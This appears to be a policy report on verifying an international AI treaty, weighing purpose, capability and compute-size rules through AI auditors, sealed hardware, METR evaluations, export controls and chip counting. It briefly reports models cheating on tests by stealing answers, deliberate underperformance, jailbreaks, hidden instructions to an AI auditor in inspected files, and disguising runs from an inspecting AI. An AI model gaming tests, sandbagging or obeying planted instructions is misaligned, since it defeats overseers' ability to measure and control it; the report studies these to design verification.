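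Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes this kind of check and calls it "resource accounting". The paper is a 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Inspectors would simulate how busy the hardware should have been and compare the result with the hardware's output, such as the number of tokens it generated. Cankaya warns that a technical mismatch could come from evasion, a mistake in the inspection software or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit in memory, and that the mismatch alone doesn't show which. The agreement will soon collapse if inspectors treat every bug as a violation, but inspections won't deter anyone if violators can blame everything on bugs. Cankaya wants both sides to agree beforehand on a series of increasingly intrusive disclosures that ends in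 a finding of either error or malice, but leaves the details open.

### Having an AI read the records

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest having an AI examine code and commands at the site, so that a company need not show its secrets to a rival's inspectors. The AI would issue a short report or just a verdict on compliance, potentially revealing nothing except whether the facility was creating new destabilizing models. Human inspectors are less suited to this because they can't avoid learning things they may later leak. Hendrycks and colleagues call the idea "speculative but increasingly plausible".

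This has since become more plausible. Rowstron (2026), in *Agentic Witnessing*, built a working example at ARIA, a British government research agency. An AI auditor runs inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a sealed part of a computer meant to keep even the machine's owner from seeing or altering what happens there. The auditor can list, read and search the owner's private files. An outsider sends it questions, and it answers true, false, unsure or error. Each answer carries at most two bits, so 40 questions can reveal at most 80 bits, less than a third of a typical encryption key and a negligible part of a model's weights.

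Rowstron tested the system on the code behind 21 computer science papers, treating the code as secret and checking five properties that each paper described. As a control, the auditor also examined code from a different paper, and it correctly told matching code from code that didn't match. Inspectors could similarly check whether the training program in the example run does what the declaration describes.

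However, the auditor sees only the files the owner supplies. Rowstron's system records a checksum for every file at the start of a session, which stops the owner from swapping files halfway through. The checksums don't show that the chips ran the programs in those files, so a company could present files for training an assistant while running something else.

Cankaya's design tries to close this gap by starting from what the machines send and receive:

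1. Simple devices on the network cables copy the traffic into and out of a group of AI servers. They reduce the copy to hashes, which are checksums that can't feasibly be worked back into the original data, and send only the hashes to the inspectors.
2. The company keeps the data and writes a manifest, which is its account of what the servers were doing at each moment.
3. At any later time, the inspectors choose some hashes at random. The company must feed the matching data into an isolated group of computers on its own premises, and it fails the check if the data is missing or doesn't match.
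4. These computers repeat the declared calculation to see whether it gives the recorded output. Inspection software, which may include AI agents, then judges whether the rules allowed the work.
5. A verdict leaves the site only if the computers that each side trusts agree on it.

Cankaya considers an approved model doing forbidden work the hardest violation to catch. In the example, this happens on June 16, when an engineer uses the finished assistant to improve the company's training code. In principle, the network devices would capture traces of both the engineer's instruction and the model's replies. Inspectors who chose the right hashes could then see that an AI was doing AI research, even though the weights had not changed since May 29.

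Random checks can find such work without covering everything. If a share p of the company's work breaks the rule, the chance that n checks include at least one violation is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With 300 checks, inspectors have a 95% chance of landing on a violation that makes up 1% of the work, however large the data center is. If the inspecting AI recognises only one violation in ten, the chance of catching it falls to 26%. The AI could also make false accusations. Cankaya expects the system to screen millions of pieces of work a day, and if the AI wrongly flagged one permitted piece in 10,000, there would be 100 false accusations per million.

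The design is also better suited to monitoring a model in use than in training. For inference, inspectors can monitor a group of a few hundred chips, using the network devices to record the text that goes in and out. During training, the chips exchange enormous amounts of numerical data, so inspectors would have to either treat the whole cluster as one group or tap much faster internal connections. Engineers are still working out whether such taps are affordable.

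### What an inspecting AI could recognise

An AI could plausibly judge much of what goes on in a data center. Cankaya describes an inspector that Hausenloy and Li built from Anthropic's Claude. The inspector used readings such as power and memory use to distinguish training from inference and to classify models by size. Anthropic's Clio system analyzes how customers use Claude and gives its staff only high-level summaries. Anthropic has chosen not to let Clio's findings trigger penalties automatically.

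The main advantage of an AI over human inspectors is that it could read every budget, message and job log at a company with thousands of employees, where a human team might sample a few hundred documents. It could notice, for example, that a team declared to be working on the assistant's politeness had spent April speeding up training programs. Inspectors could also run newer software on old records, which would deter violators because they would have to fool inspection methods that did not yet exist.

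But even an AI that reads more thoroughly than a person has only records of what people did and wrote. If an executive wrote that the new model would replace half the research staff, the AI would probably find the message, which would be strong evidence of intent. If nobody wrote such a message, the AI would have the same ambiguous evidence as a person and face the same statistical limit on telling the two purposes apart. Cankaya acknowledges that the intended purpose of a computation "can be hard to define programmatically" and that screening for forbidden uses involves judgement calls.

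Whether an auditor can answer a question about a training run depends on how the question is worded. An auditor can use the logs to answer "Did an AI agent edit the next model's training code on June 16?" But "Is the company training this model in order to automate AI research?" may have no answer on May 29, because the people who will decide have not made up their minds. An auditor working correctly in Rowstron's system would then have to reply "unsure".

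### What each side would have to trust

Rowstron's system requires everyone to trust the sealed hardware and its maker, which is a lot to ask of rival governments. The security firm Trail of Bits audited a similar system, which Meta built so that AI could summarise WhatsApp messages without Meta being able to read them. In *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), Trail of Bits reports that it found several vulnerabilities that compromised users' privacy, and that Meta fixed them before launch. Gloria Z's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (2026) finds it unclear whether the security assumptions behind such hardware are acceptable for monitoring AI.

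A small AI model can run entirely inside the sealed hardware, but harder questions currently need a leading commercial model that runs elsewhere. Using one means the owner of the files also has to trust the AI company that supplies it. Rowstron expects newer chips to remove this trade-off eventually.

The company under inspection could also hide instructions to the auditor in its files, such as a code comment telling it to ignore errors. Rowstron doesn't think anyone can keep such text out, because the auditor has to read the files. The system instead keeps a signed record of everything the auditor read, so that the company can't later deny having supplied the file. That would help in a lawsuit, where a judge could order the company to produce the record. It would help less under a treaty, because only the company can decrypt the detailed record, and a foreign inspector has no judge who could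 order the company to produce it.

Cankaya thinks rival states should stop looking for a complex chip that both can trust, since nuclear arms control researchers have produced only extremely simple ones in three decades of trying. In Cankaya's design, the company, the inspectors and a third party would each bring their own computers, and all of them would have to agree on a verdict. Both sides would only have to examine and accept simple parts, such as a piece of glass that splits a beam of light between two cables.

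This makes verification depend much more on physical security. Guards and cameras would have to watch who entered the building and what they touched. Inspectors would have to be confident that no data left by an unmonitored route, such as radio signals or the power lines. Cankaya hopes to keep the cost below 10% of that of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1%, but nobody has built the complete system.

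Neither side is likely to accept an inspecting AI that the other controls. They could choose one whose weights are public, so that both could study it, but then a violator could test ways to disguise its training run on a private copy until one worked. Cankaya lists manipulation, inaccuracy and hidden backdoors among the unsolved problems.

### Export controls that depend on purpose

Governments already use purpose as a legal test in export controls on AI chips and models. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires licences for some goods because of what they can do and for others because of what the buyer will do with them. BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) applies end-use controls to AI training. A company may need a licence to supply advanced chips to a cloud provider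 if it has "knowledge" that the provider will use them to train a model for a Chinese company, and that the model will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Chips already abroad may also require a licence if their use changes in this way.

Much depends on how the export regulations define "knowledge", which includes "an awareness of a high probability" that something is true or will happen, in the wording quoted on a compliance blog at NYU. Officials can infer such awareness when someone deliberately avoided finding out. BIS adds that exporters may not "self-blind". The law firm Miller & Chevalier points out that the policy statement puts cloud providers on notice about what their Chinese customers may be doing, which could make it easier for BIS to argue that a provider knew.

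This makes a purpose rule much easier to enforce. BIS has to show what the exporter knew, or chose to ignore, about the use of a Chinese company's model, rather than prove why the company trained it. An American exporter has contracts and emails that American courts can order it to hand over, and it can lose its business if it lies. Treaty inspectors would usually be asking about the developer itself, whose government might be helping it hide the answer.

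BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case review of applications to sell Nvidia's H200 or comparable chips to China if the exporter meets certain conditions. The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military, military-intelligence, nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons uses. It must also describe how the buyer will screen its own customers and list intended cloud customers from China and seven other places. If the buyer rents out computing, the exporter must verify that models trained on the chips won't pass to undisclosed users without permission.

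An independent American laboratory has to test the speed, memory and connections of a sample of chips from every shipment, but no laboratory can test whether a chip is for military use. BIS says it will routinely check relevant parts of the exporter's statements by whatever methods it thinks appropriate, but the evidence about use is largely what the exporter and buyer have written.

A newer rule relies less on purpose. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that chips are going to a data center that will supply a significant amount of computing to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. This applies even if the exporter knows of no military plan. The requirement depends on who gets the computing and how much, and a data center can look up both in its customer accounts.

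The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to the rule, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 scores about 16,000 at 16 bits, so about 750 H100s reach the threshold. The example run uses more than 130 times that many chips.

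The November rule keeps one exemption based on function. It doesn't apply to commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show people on shopping sites and social media, because BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. This exemption is more manageable than one for "commercial AI" would be, since recommending products is a fairly narrow task, but somebody still has to check that the chips are used for it and continue to be.

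End use matters even more for the models themselves, because the November rule also removed the entry for AI model weights from the American control list. Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, explains that many countries' controls can cover unlisted software and data if they are destined for weapons of mass destruction, or for military use in a country under a UN arms embargo. Brockmann thinks training data can reveal intention, because developers select and label it to suit their goals. Arms manufacturers often build their own data sets, which makes the data's purpose easier to see.

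That is good evidence for a model trained to find tanks in aerial photographs, but not for the example run, whose 52 trillion tokens of web pages, books and code suit almost any goal. Brockmann accepts that export controls can't cover every transfer of general-purpose models and data without seriously disrupting AI development and trade. The transfers are also hard for officials to detect, since a model can cross a border as a file. Officials may need digital forensics to prove a violation.

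False alarms are more dangerous under MAIM than under export controls. If BIS wrongly refuses a licence, an American company loses a sale and a foreign one has to look elsewhere, but a government that wrongly decides a rival's training run has a forbidden purpose may attack the data center. So even if "knowledge" works tolerably well as a test for exporters, that doesn't show that rival states could safely use purpose as a test for each other.

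### Which violations a purpose rule would catch

A purpose rule would catch a company that openly pursues the forbidden purpose. OpenAI has announced such a goal, so inspectors enforcing the specimen rule could use its public statements as evidence. The rule would also catch a company that carelessly declared an office assistant and then spent all of post-training on training the model to make training programs faster, or one whose budget, internal messages or former employees contradicted its declaration.

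These cases would probably become rarer after the first penalties. Companies would stop announcing such goals, and their lawyers would tell staff what not to put in writing. This would hinder violators, because a project with several hundred people is hard to run if nobody may write down what it is for. The rule might therefore slow some projects that inspectors never detected. It would also affect candid companies most, because those that had always kept their plans vague would have little to change.

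Inspectors would miss a company that had not yet decided whether to use its model for research. Its board might resolve to train a general model, sell an assistant, and consider research uses after seeing the test results. Every record would then be consistent with a declaration that the run was for an assistant, and even the full minutes would show only that the board had left research uses open. If the treaty counted that as a violation, it would forbid nearly every large run.

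Mixed purposes would be just as hard to deal with. A company that expects its model to both earn money and speed up its research can document the commercial purpose at length, and inspectors would find the documents accurate. The inspectors would still have to show that the company also had the research purpose, and that this purpose mattered enough to break the rule. Unless the two governments had agreed on how to measure that, they would probably argue about each case.

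A treaty could deal with later changes by requiring a new declaration whenever the use of a model changed, much as American export law does for chips. But a change in how a model is used is harder to detect than a change in who uses the chips. When a data center starts serving a Chinese company, there is a new customer, a contract and a bill. When the company in the example run starts using its assistant for AI research on June 16, the owner, the weights and the chips stay the same. The evidence is in that day's instructions and job logs, and inspectors would find it only if they were still monitoring how the company used the model.

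## Prohibiting a capability and testing for it

Under a capability rule, it would not matter when the company decided to use its office assistant for AI research. If the model can do such research without human direction, the company broke the rule by training it, even if nobody ever asks it to. Inspectors could test the model, so they would not need the board's minutes or anyone's testimony. Baker's example of a ban on models that reach a set level of hacking ability is also a capability rule.

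The short specimen forbids training "a model that can do AI research without human direction", which is too vague to test. A version that inspectors could apply might read:

> No party shall train a model that completes at least 50% of the 60 AI research tasks in the secret annex, without human help, when the joint inspectorate tests it with the best available tools and up to $10,000 of inference per task.

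The numbers are invented, but a usable rule would need numbers like them, and negotiators could argue about every one.

### Which tasks, what score and whose tools

AI research includes speeding up a training program, finding out why a run went wrong, and deciding which of ten ideas should get a month of computing time. Models are much better at the first task than the last, so the mix of tasks in a test largely determines which models pass. A government would fill the annex with choices between research directions if it wanted a lenient rule, and with slow programs to speed up if it wanted a strict one.

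The tasks also have to stay secret, or a developer could train a model to fail them. But the model runs on the developer's chips, so the developer could read each task as the inspectors submit it. When METR tests models with public weights, it tries to protect its private tasks by looking for a hosting company that keeps no data. Rival governments would want a stronger guarantee than a hosting company's promise.

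The score is partly luck. If the 60 tasks are a random sample of AI research work, a model that could do 45% of all such work would still complete 30 or more of them about a quarter of the time, a false alarm. A model that could do 55% would complete fewer than 30 about 18% of the time, a miss. With 600 tasks, each error would occur less than 1% of the time, but the inference could cost $6 million, and somebody would have to write 600 tasks that no model had seen.

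A score also depends on the model's setup, meaning the software that gives the model tools, stores its notes and determines when it tries again. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize, which runs the test. If a treaty set its limit at 80% on such a test, the same model would be legal with one setup and illegal with the other. The specimen calls for "the best available tools" for this reason, but the developer probably has the best tools for its own model and does not want to lend them to inspectors.

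The limit on inference matters just as much. Suppose a model solves a task on 5% of its attempts and can check whether each attempt worked, as when the task is to make a program run faster. With 50 attempts, it would succeed 92% of the time. The $10,000 limit is therefore a guess about how much a violator would spend, and a company with 100,000 chips could spend far more on a problem it cared about.

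The words "without human help" exclude much of what worries governments. METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave participants eight hours to speed up a post-training program and randomly assigned them to use either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Humans were in charge in both groups, so a test of what a model can do without human help would not detect this difference.

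Developers currently decide who tests their models and for how long. Before Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September, METR (2026) had ten business days of access and used five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it. METR was gathering evidence about whether the model would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research, and said it was not checking compliance with any company threshold. Treaty inspectors would need a right to test, more time, and a report the developer couldn't edit.

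### How METR measures research ability

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which expresses a model's ability in hours of skilled human work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled people attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. A model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts its chance of success from the human time. In simplified form, the curve is

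chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is 50%. A time horizon of two hours therefore means that the model would succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours, whatever time the model itself takes.

The length of task a model can handle depends heavily on the success rate required. If h is 27 hours and k is 0.8 (an invented but plausible value), the same model has an 80% chance of success on tasks of about 4.8 hours, but a 99% chance only on tasks of about five minutes. In a treaty, "a time horizon of one day" would therefore be almost meaningless without a stated success rate.

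METR's latest measurements, published on November 20, 2026, show that models' time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimization tasks, the models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

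The new suite also includes work that a computer can't score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), one task asked models to design an AI evaluation that METR's researchers might use. The staff judged none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. The models are improving, though. On evaluation design, Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", while models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar".

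According to the title of METR's report, these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". One reason is the time it takes to compare models with people. Two attempts by human specialists at each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours. In January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks in its suite that took eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) notes that the human times in the November suite are also mostly estimates. Another reason is that models become too capable for the tests. By May, METR was warning that its older suite gave unreliable measurements above 16 hours. Tasks that call for judgement also need human graders, who are slow and may disagree, so METR has only a few such tasks and can't yet establish a trend from them.

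Statisticians have found the trend more reliable than the individual readings. A blogger writing as ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the variation between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A true horizon of 27 hours could then be measured as anything from 12 to 62 hours. This is a problem for a treaty because an inspector has to determine which side of a line one model is on, and a reliable doubling time is only enough for forecasting. At the current pace, horizons take 4.3 months to grow by a factor of 2.3, which is longer than the whole example run.

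Time horizons are also an uneven measure of capability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recomputed the horizons of 26 AI models from 228 tasks without assuming that each tenfold increase in human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Between two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. Raising a model's horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a developer than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. Time horizons also depend on the kind of work. METR (2026) found them 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by looking at the screen than for software and research tasks.

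Work inside AI companies is messier than METR's tasks, and OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on the tasks its employees assign them than on the easier tasks in METR's original suite. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared company data with extrapolations from METR's chart. At an 80% success rate, the models handled real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The extrapolations were roughly nine hours and six hours, or 33 and 41 times as long. Some of the employees' tasks may have been impossible for anyone, which would make the models look worse than they are. Even so, two governments could agree to forbid models that do "a day of research work" and be thinking of very different models.

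### The companies' own thresholds

The major developers have policies that require extra precautions when their models reach certain levels of ability at AI research. These are the closest existing equivalent of a capability rule. The table gives slightly simplified versions of the thresholds that the three companies published in 2025.

| Company and policy | One threshold | A further threshold |
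|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | A model can do all the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely | AI progress speeds up so that one year brings as much as two average years between 2018 and 2024 |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | A model helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would, compared with 2024 | A model outdoes human research scientists, or a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
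| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | The use of a model has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | A model can do all the work of any Google team that is improving AI, at about the same cost |

None of these thresholds is a test score, and several depend on how fast the company's research is going, which nobody can measure until the model has been in use for some time. By the time OpenAI could confirm that new generations had arrived five times as fast for several months, it would already have trained the models that the treaty was supposed to prevent. A company watching for danger in its own work can accept this delay, but a treaty would need a threshold that inspectors could apply sooner.

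Anthropic's doubling threshold has already become hard to apply. METR spent part of the autumn assessing how much AI was accelerating research at the company. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's central estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own research work probably caused most of the gain. Its comparison period differs from the one in Anthropic's policy, so the two doublings aren't equivalent. But even with unusually good access, the evaluators were left with that wide range, and METR reports that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

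The companies' own judgements can also be challenged. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that the risk from automated research was low and found that the company's report did not adequately support it. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR criticised for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before it could do all of the work itself.

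### Before, during and after the run

The rule forbids training a model with a certain ability, but when the example run begins on March 1, there is no model to test. An inspector who wants to prevent a violation has to rely on a forecast of what the model will be able to do.

Developers are good at forecasting the loss, which measures how well a model predicts text. In 2023, OpenAI reported that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. It also predicted GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems from runs that used at most a thousandth. But it acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict. On one test, scores had fallen as models got larger, until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

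Ability on a long task is harder to forecast than the loss because small improvements on each step can sharply raise the chance of completing the whole task. Suppose a research task has 100 steps, and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes the task 0.6% of the time. At 99% per step it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it succeeds 90% of the time. A forecaster who was wrong by a few percentage points about single steps could therefore be wrong by tens of percentage points about the task. Real models can notice and repair some mistakes, which makes the change less abrupt.

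A model's average performance over many tasks is easier to predict, but it doesn't show whether the model can do a particular task. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An inspector who had correctly predicted GPT-5's time horizon would still not have known which of these tasks it could do.

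Trends can also change. METR's original data, covering 2019 to 2025, showed time horizons doubling about every seven months. At that pace, a time horizon of one hour in March 2025 would have grown to about seven hours by November 2026, roughly a quarter of the 27 hours that METR found on its new tasks. The change of tasks accounts for some of the difference, but probably not most of it, since the doubling time has fallen by about half.

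Even the loss has fallen unexpectedly fast. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined OpenAI's figures for 13 models, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code. The average loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, then began falling by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. The probability the models typically gave the correct next token had been growing by 2% a year and was now growing by 17%. OpenAI may have predicted this from its own small experiments, but a rival government extrapolating the earlier trend would not have. CSET reaches a similar conclusion about automated research generally. It says an "intelligence explosion" may be hard to detect or rule out in advance because people interpret the same data through different assumptions.

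During the run, inspectors could test checkpoints. Suppose they take a copy of the weights on April 14, halfway through. The copy has had no post-training, so it will continue a piece of text but is poorly prepared to spend a week on a research problem. The inspectors would have to post-train it themselves or make the company do it. METR's tests would then take at least one or two weeks, and the run would complete another 8% to 16% of its computing in that time unless the inspectors made the company leave its chips idle. They could stop the run if the checkpoint exceeded the limit, but even if it didn't, the finished model still might.

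Testing checkpoints during training is still the best way to apply the rule. A company that wants to comply could monitor its own test results and stop training early, and inspectors could test more often as scores approached the prohibited level. This would work well if capability rose smoothly and post-training added a predictable amount, but no one can guarantee either.

By the middle of June, inspectors can test the finished assistant properly, but by then the forbidden model exists. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fit on a pocket-sized drive. The inspectors can order the company to delete the weights, but they can't easily confirm that no copy survives. This is a strong reason for negotiators to consider limiting computing as a stand-in for capability, since inspectors can add up computing during a run.

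### Why a failed test proves little

A model has an ability if some combination of instructions, tools, inference and further training lets it do the task. One genuine success therefore proves that the model has the ability, but to prove that it doesn't, inspectors would have to try every combination, including ones nobody has invented yet.

"Genuine" needs checking, because models sometimes cheat. METR searches its results for runs in which a model exploited a flaw in the scoring, using both software and human reviewers. OpenAI's models went further when they stole a test's answers from Hugging Face. (That would have been worthless as evidence of research ability, though quite good evidence of hacking ability.)

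A failure is weak evidence even about the setup that inspectors used. If a model fails all six attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be as high as 39%, at the 95% confidence level. To show that the rate was below 1%, inspectors would need about 300 failures in a row. Those failures still wouldn't show how the model would perform in a different setup, and the two scores on ARC-AGI-3 were almost 30 percentage points apart.

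A developer or a model may also underperform deliberately. For this reason, METR used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance and asked OpenAI for written assurances, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025).

Inspectors can compensate with a safety margin. They could train a copy of the model on similar research tasks before testing it, give it more inference than anyone is likely to buy, and set the legal limit well below the level that worries them. For example, if they worry about models with a horizon of 160 hours, they might forbid any model that scores above 40 hours. Each precaution reduces misses but adds false alarms. Companies would fight over the margin because the penalty falls on a model that may have cost billions of dollars to train.

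A certificate would also have to expire. Developers keep improving the software around their models, so a model that doesn't show the prohibited capability when tested in June might show it in December with the same weights. Inspectors who wanted to be sure would have to retest every large model in service whenever this software got noticeably better, including models whose weights anyone can download, which would be nearly impossible to recall.

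### A limit that products will soon exceed

The main objection to a capability rule is that commercial models already do much of what it would forbid. OpenAI sells the models behind its automated "research intern". Fortune (2026) reported that several of the company's teams have stopped holding office hours for researchers with technical problems because agents now handle much of that work. A treaty limit below the level of these models would forbid the industry's main products, while a limit above it would permit everything companies do now, including most of what prompted the treaty.

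AI products would soon reach a limit set above their current capabilities. If governments prohibited models with a time horizon of more than 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, the leading models would reach that limit in a little over nine months, starting from 27 hours and doubling every 3.6 months. Treaties commonly take longer than that to negotiate. Once they reached it, companies would have to stop improving their coding tools, at least in the ways the test measured. That would hurt customers who wanted a program written as much as those who wanted an automated researcher.

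Supporters of such a rule can reply that a model's danger depends on what it can do, whatever anyone intends. A thief who copies the office assistant's weights, or a government that takes over the company, gets the model's research ability without the company's good intentions. The Security Council's experience with Iran supports this reply, since it was easier to judge what the missiles could carry than what their engineers had designed them for.

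The reply is right about the danger, and it rebuts the view that a commercial motive should exempt a model. But governments that adopt the rule are still agreeing to limit valuable products, and they would do better to say so at the start than to hope that a clever choice of test will let them avoid it.

The most promising choice would be to test research judgement, where models are still weak, rather than engineering. That might keep today's coding tools legal while forbidding the system that governments fear. But evaluators measure judgement less well than other capabilities. Human graders working for rival governments would have to score a handful of tasks on which even METR can't yet establish a trend. A grader who wanted to stop a competitor's model could do so just by giving its research proposals high scores.

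### The American order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A US government order in June 2026 looks like an early capability rule because it forced an AI company to withdraw models. On June 12 the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic disabled all access to both late that Friday. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, but did not apply to Anthropic's other models, according to *Commerce Department forces Anthropic to disable two AI models* (The Standing, 2026).

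The government did not publish the order. Anthropic described it as an export controls directive that cited "national security authorities", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. That phrase refers to a legal power but does not explain why the government used it. According to The Standing, an anonymous tracker of government actions, the stated reason was a belief that someone had found a way to "jailbreak" Fable 5, meaning to get it to do things that Anthropic had trained it to refuse. The letter reportedly gave no details of the method. On these accounts, the government did not cite a test result, a threshold or AI research.

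The restrictions lasted 18 days. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter dated June 30 that it no longer needed a licence to export the models. The government lifted the controls after Anthropic added more safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*, and the company restored access the next day.

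Capability probably explains why the government chose these two models, since a jailbreak matters only if the model can do something dangerous. But the order doesn't seem to have used capability as its test. As described, it left Americans free to use the models, and it ended because Anthropic had made them harder to misuse, with no suggestion that they had become less capable. The government restricted who could use the models' capabilities, but did not require Anthropic to destroy the weights or stop training successors.

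A treaty banning models that can do AI research would have to settle whether a model counts as capable if it can do the work but refuses, which the order left open. Export controls can reasonably rely on refusals, because the government is worried about outsiders and the developer wants to keep them out. Under a treaty, the developer is under suspicion, and it can remove the refusals from its own model at any time. Inspectors would therefore have to test a version without refusals, which is the version a developer would least want to hand to a foreign government.

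## Prohibiting training above a given size

Inspectors can start enforcing a scale rule when training begins, whereas under a capability rule they have to wait for a model they can test. The specimen scale rule forbids training runs of more than 10^26 FLOP without a licence. The example run performs about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP a day, so it would exceed that limit late on March 29, its 29th day. If the company had no licence, inspectors could have the run stopped with two thirds of the training still to do.

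A run of this size is also hard to hide. Performing 10^26 FLOP in 90 days takes about 32,000 H100s at the example run's efficiency. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* puts the price of 16 H100s in 2025 at about $500,000, so the chips alone would cost about a billion dollars. They would draw more than 22 megawatts before cooling and need a fast network to connect them. A finished model is much easier to hide. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run.

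### Counting the chips

Verification would start with finding the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, recommends tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centers, because few factories make the chips and developers may learn to spread one training run over many buildings. Inspectors would count the chips at each declared site, check their identifiers, and install cameras to make sure nobody removed any. Servers around the world could also check a chip's location by sending it signals, since the delay in each answer limits how far away the chip can be. That would need better security, because anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could make another device answer in its place.

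None of this finds undeclared chips. If inspectors located 99% of a country's five million chips, the missing 50,000 could still complete a 10^26 FLOP run in 58 days. Barnett worries about smuggled chips, chips in military data centers, and governments that stockpile chips before a ban. Even a state that has tracked all its chips must convince its rivals that it has. It helps inspectors that most of the world's AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centers.

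Once inspectors know how many chips a site has, they can calculate the most computing it could have done. At full rated speed, 100,000 H100s would perform 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. A site with fewer than about 12,900 H100s couldn't reach 10^26 FLOP in that time even at that speed, so inspectors could largely leave it alone. But several small sites might share one run. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues deliberately assume that developers will be able to do this with little loss of efficiency, which would mean monitoring small data centers too. The treaty also has to specify how to count operations on less precise numbers, because chips perform them faster.

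### Finding out what the chips did

Large sites need closer checks. In a year, the 100,000 chips used in the example run could perform 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP at 40% of their rated speed, enough for twelve runs at the limit. To show that it complied, the company would have to account for about 92% of its chip time, so that the remainder would be too little for a secret run above 10^26 FLOP.

Showing compliance with a size limit is easier than explaining the purpose of the work. The company only has to show that no single model received more computing than the limit allows, not who or what designed each experiment.

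Verification could start with logs that contain everything needed to repeat a training run, including the code, the data and regular checkpoints. The company writes these logs itself, so inspectors would check them by re-running samples. Suppose the company saves a checkpoint every hour, and inspectors choose 20 of the run's 2,160 hours at random. For each one, a separate group of computers loads the checkpoint from the start of that hour, repeats the training on the recorded data and compares the resulting weights with the next checkpoint. If the company had falsified the logs for a tenth of the hours, inspectors would have an 88% chance of choosing at least one falsified hour. Repeating one hour of the run takes 1,000 chips about four days, but all 20 hours amount to less than 1% of the original computing.

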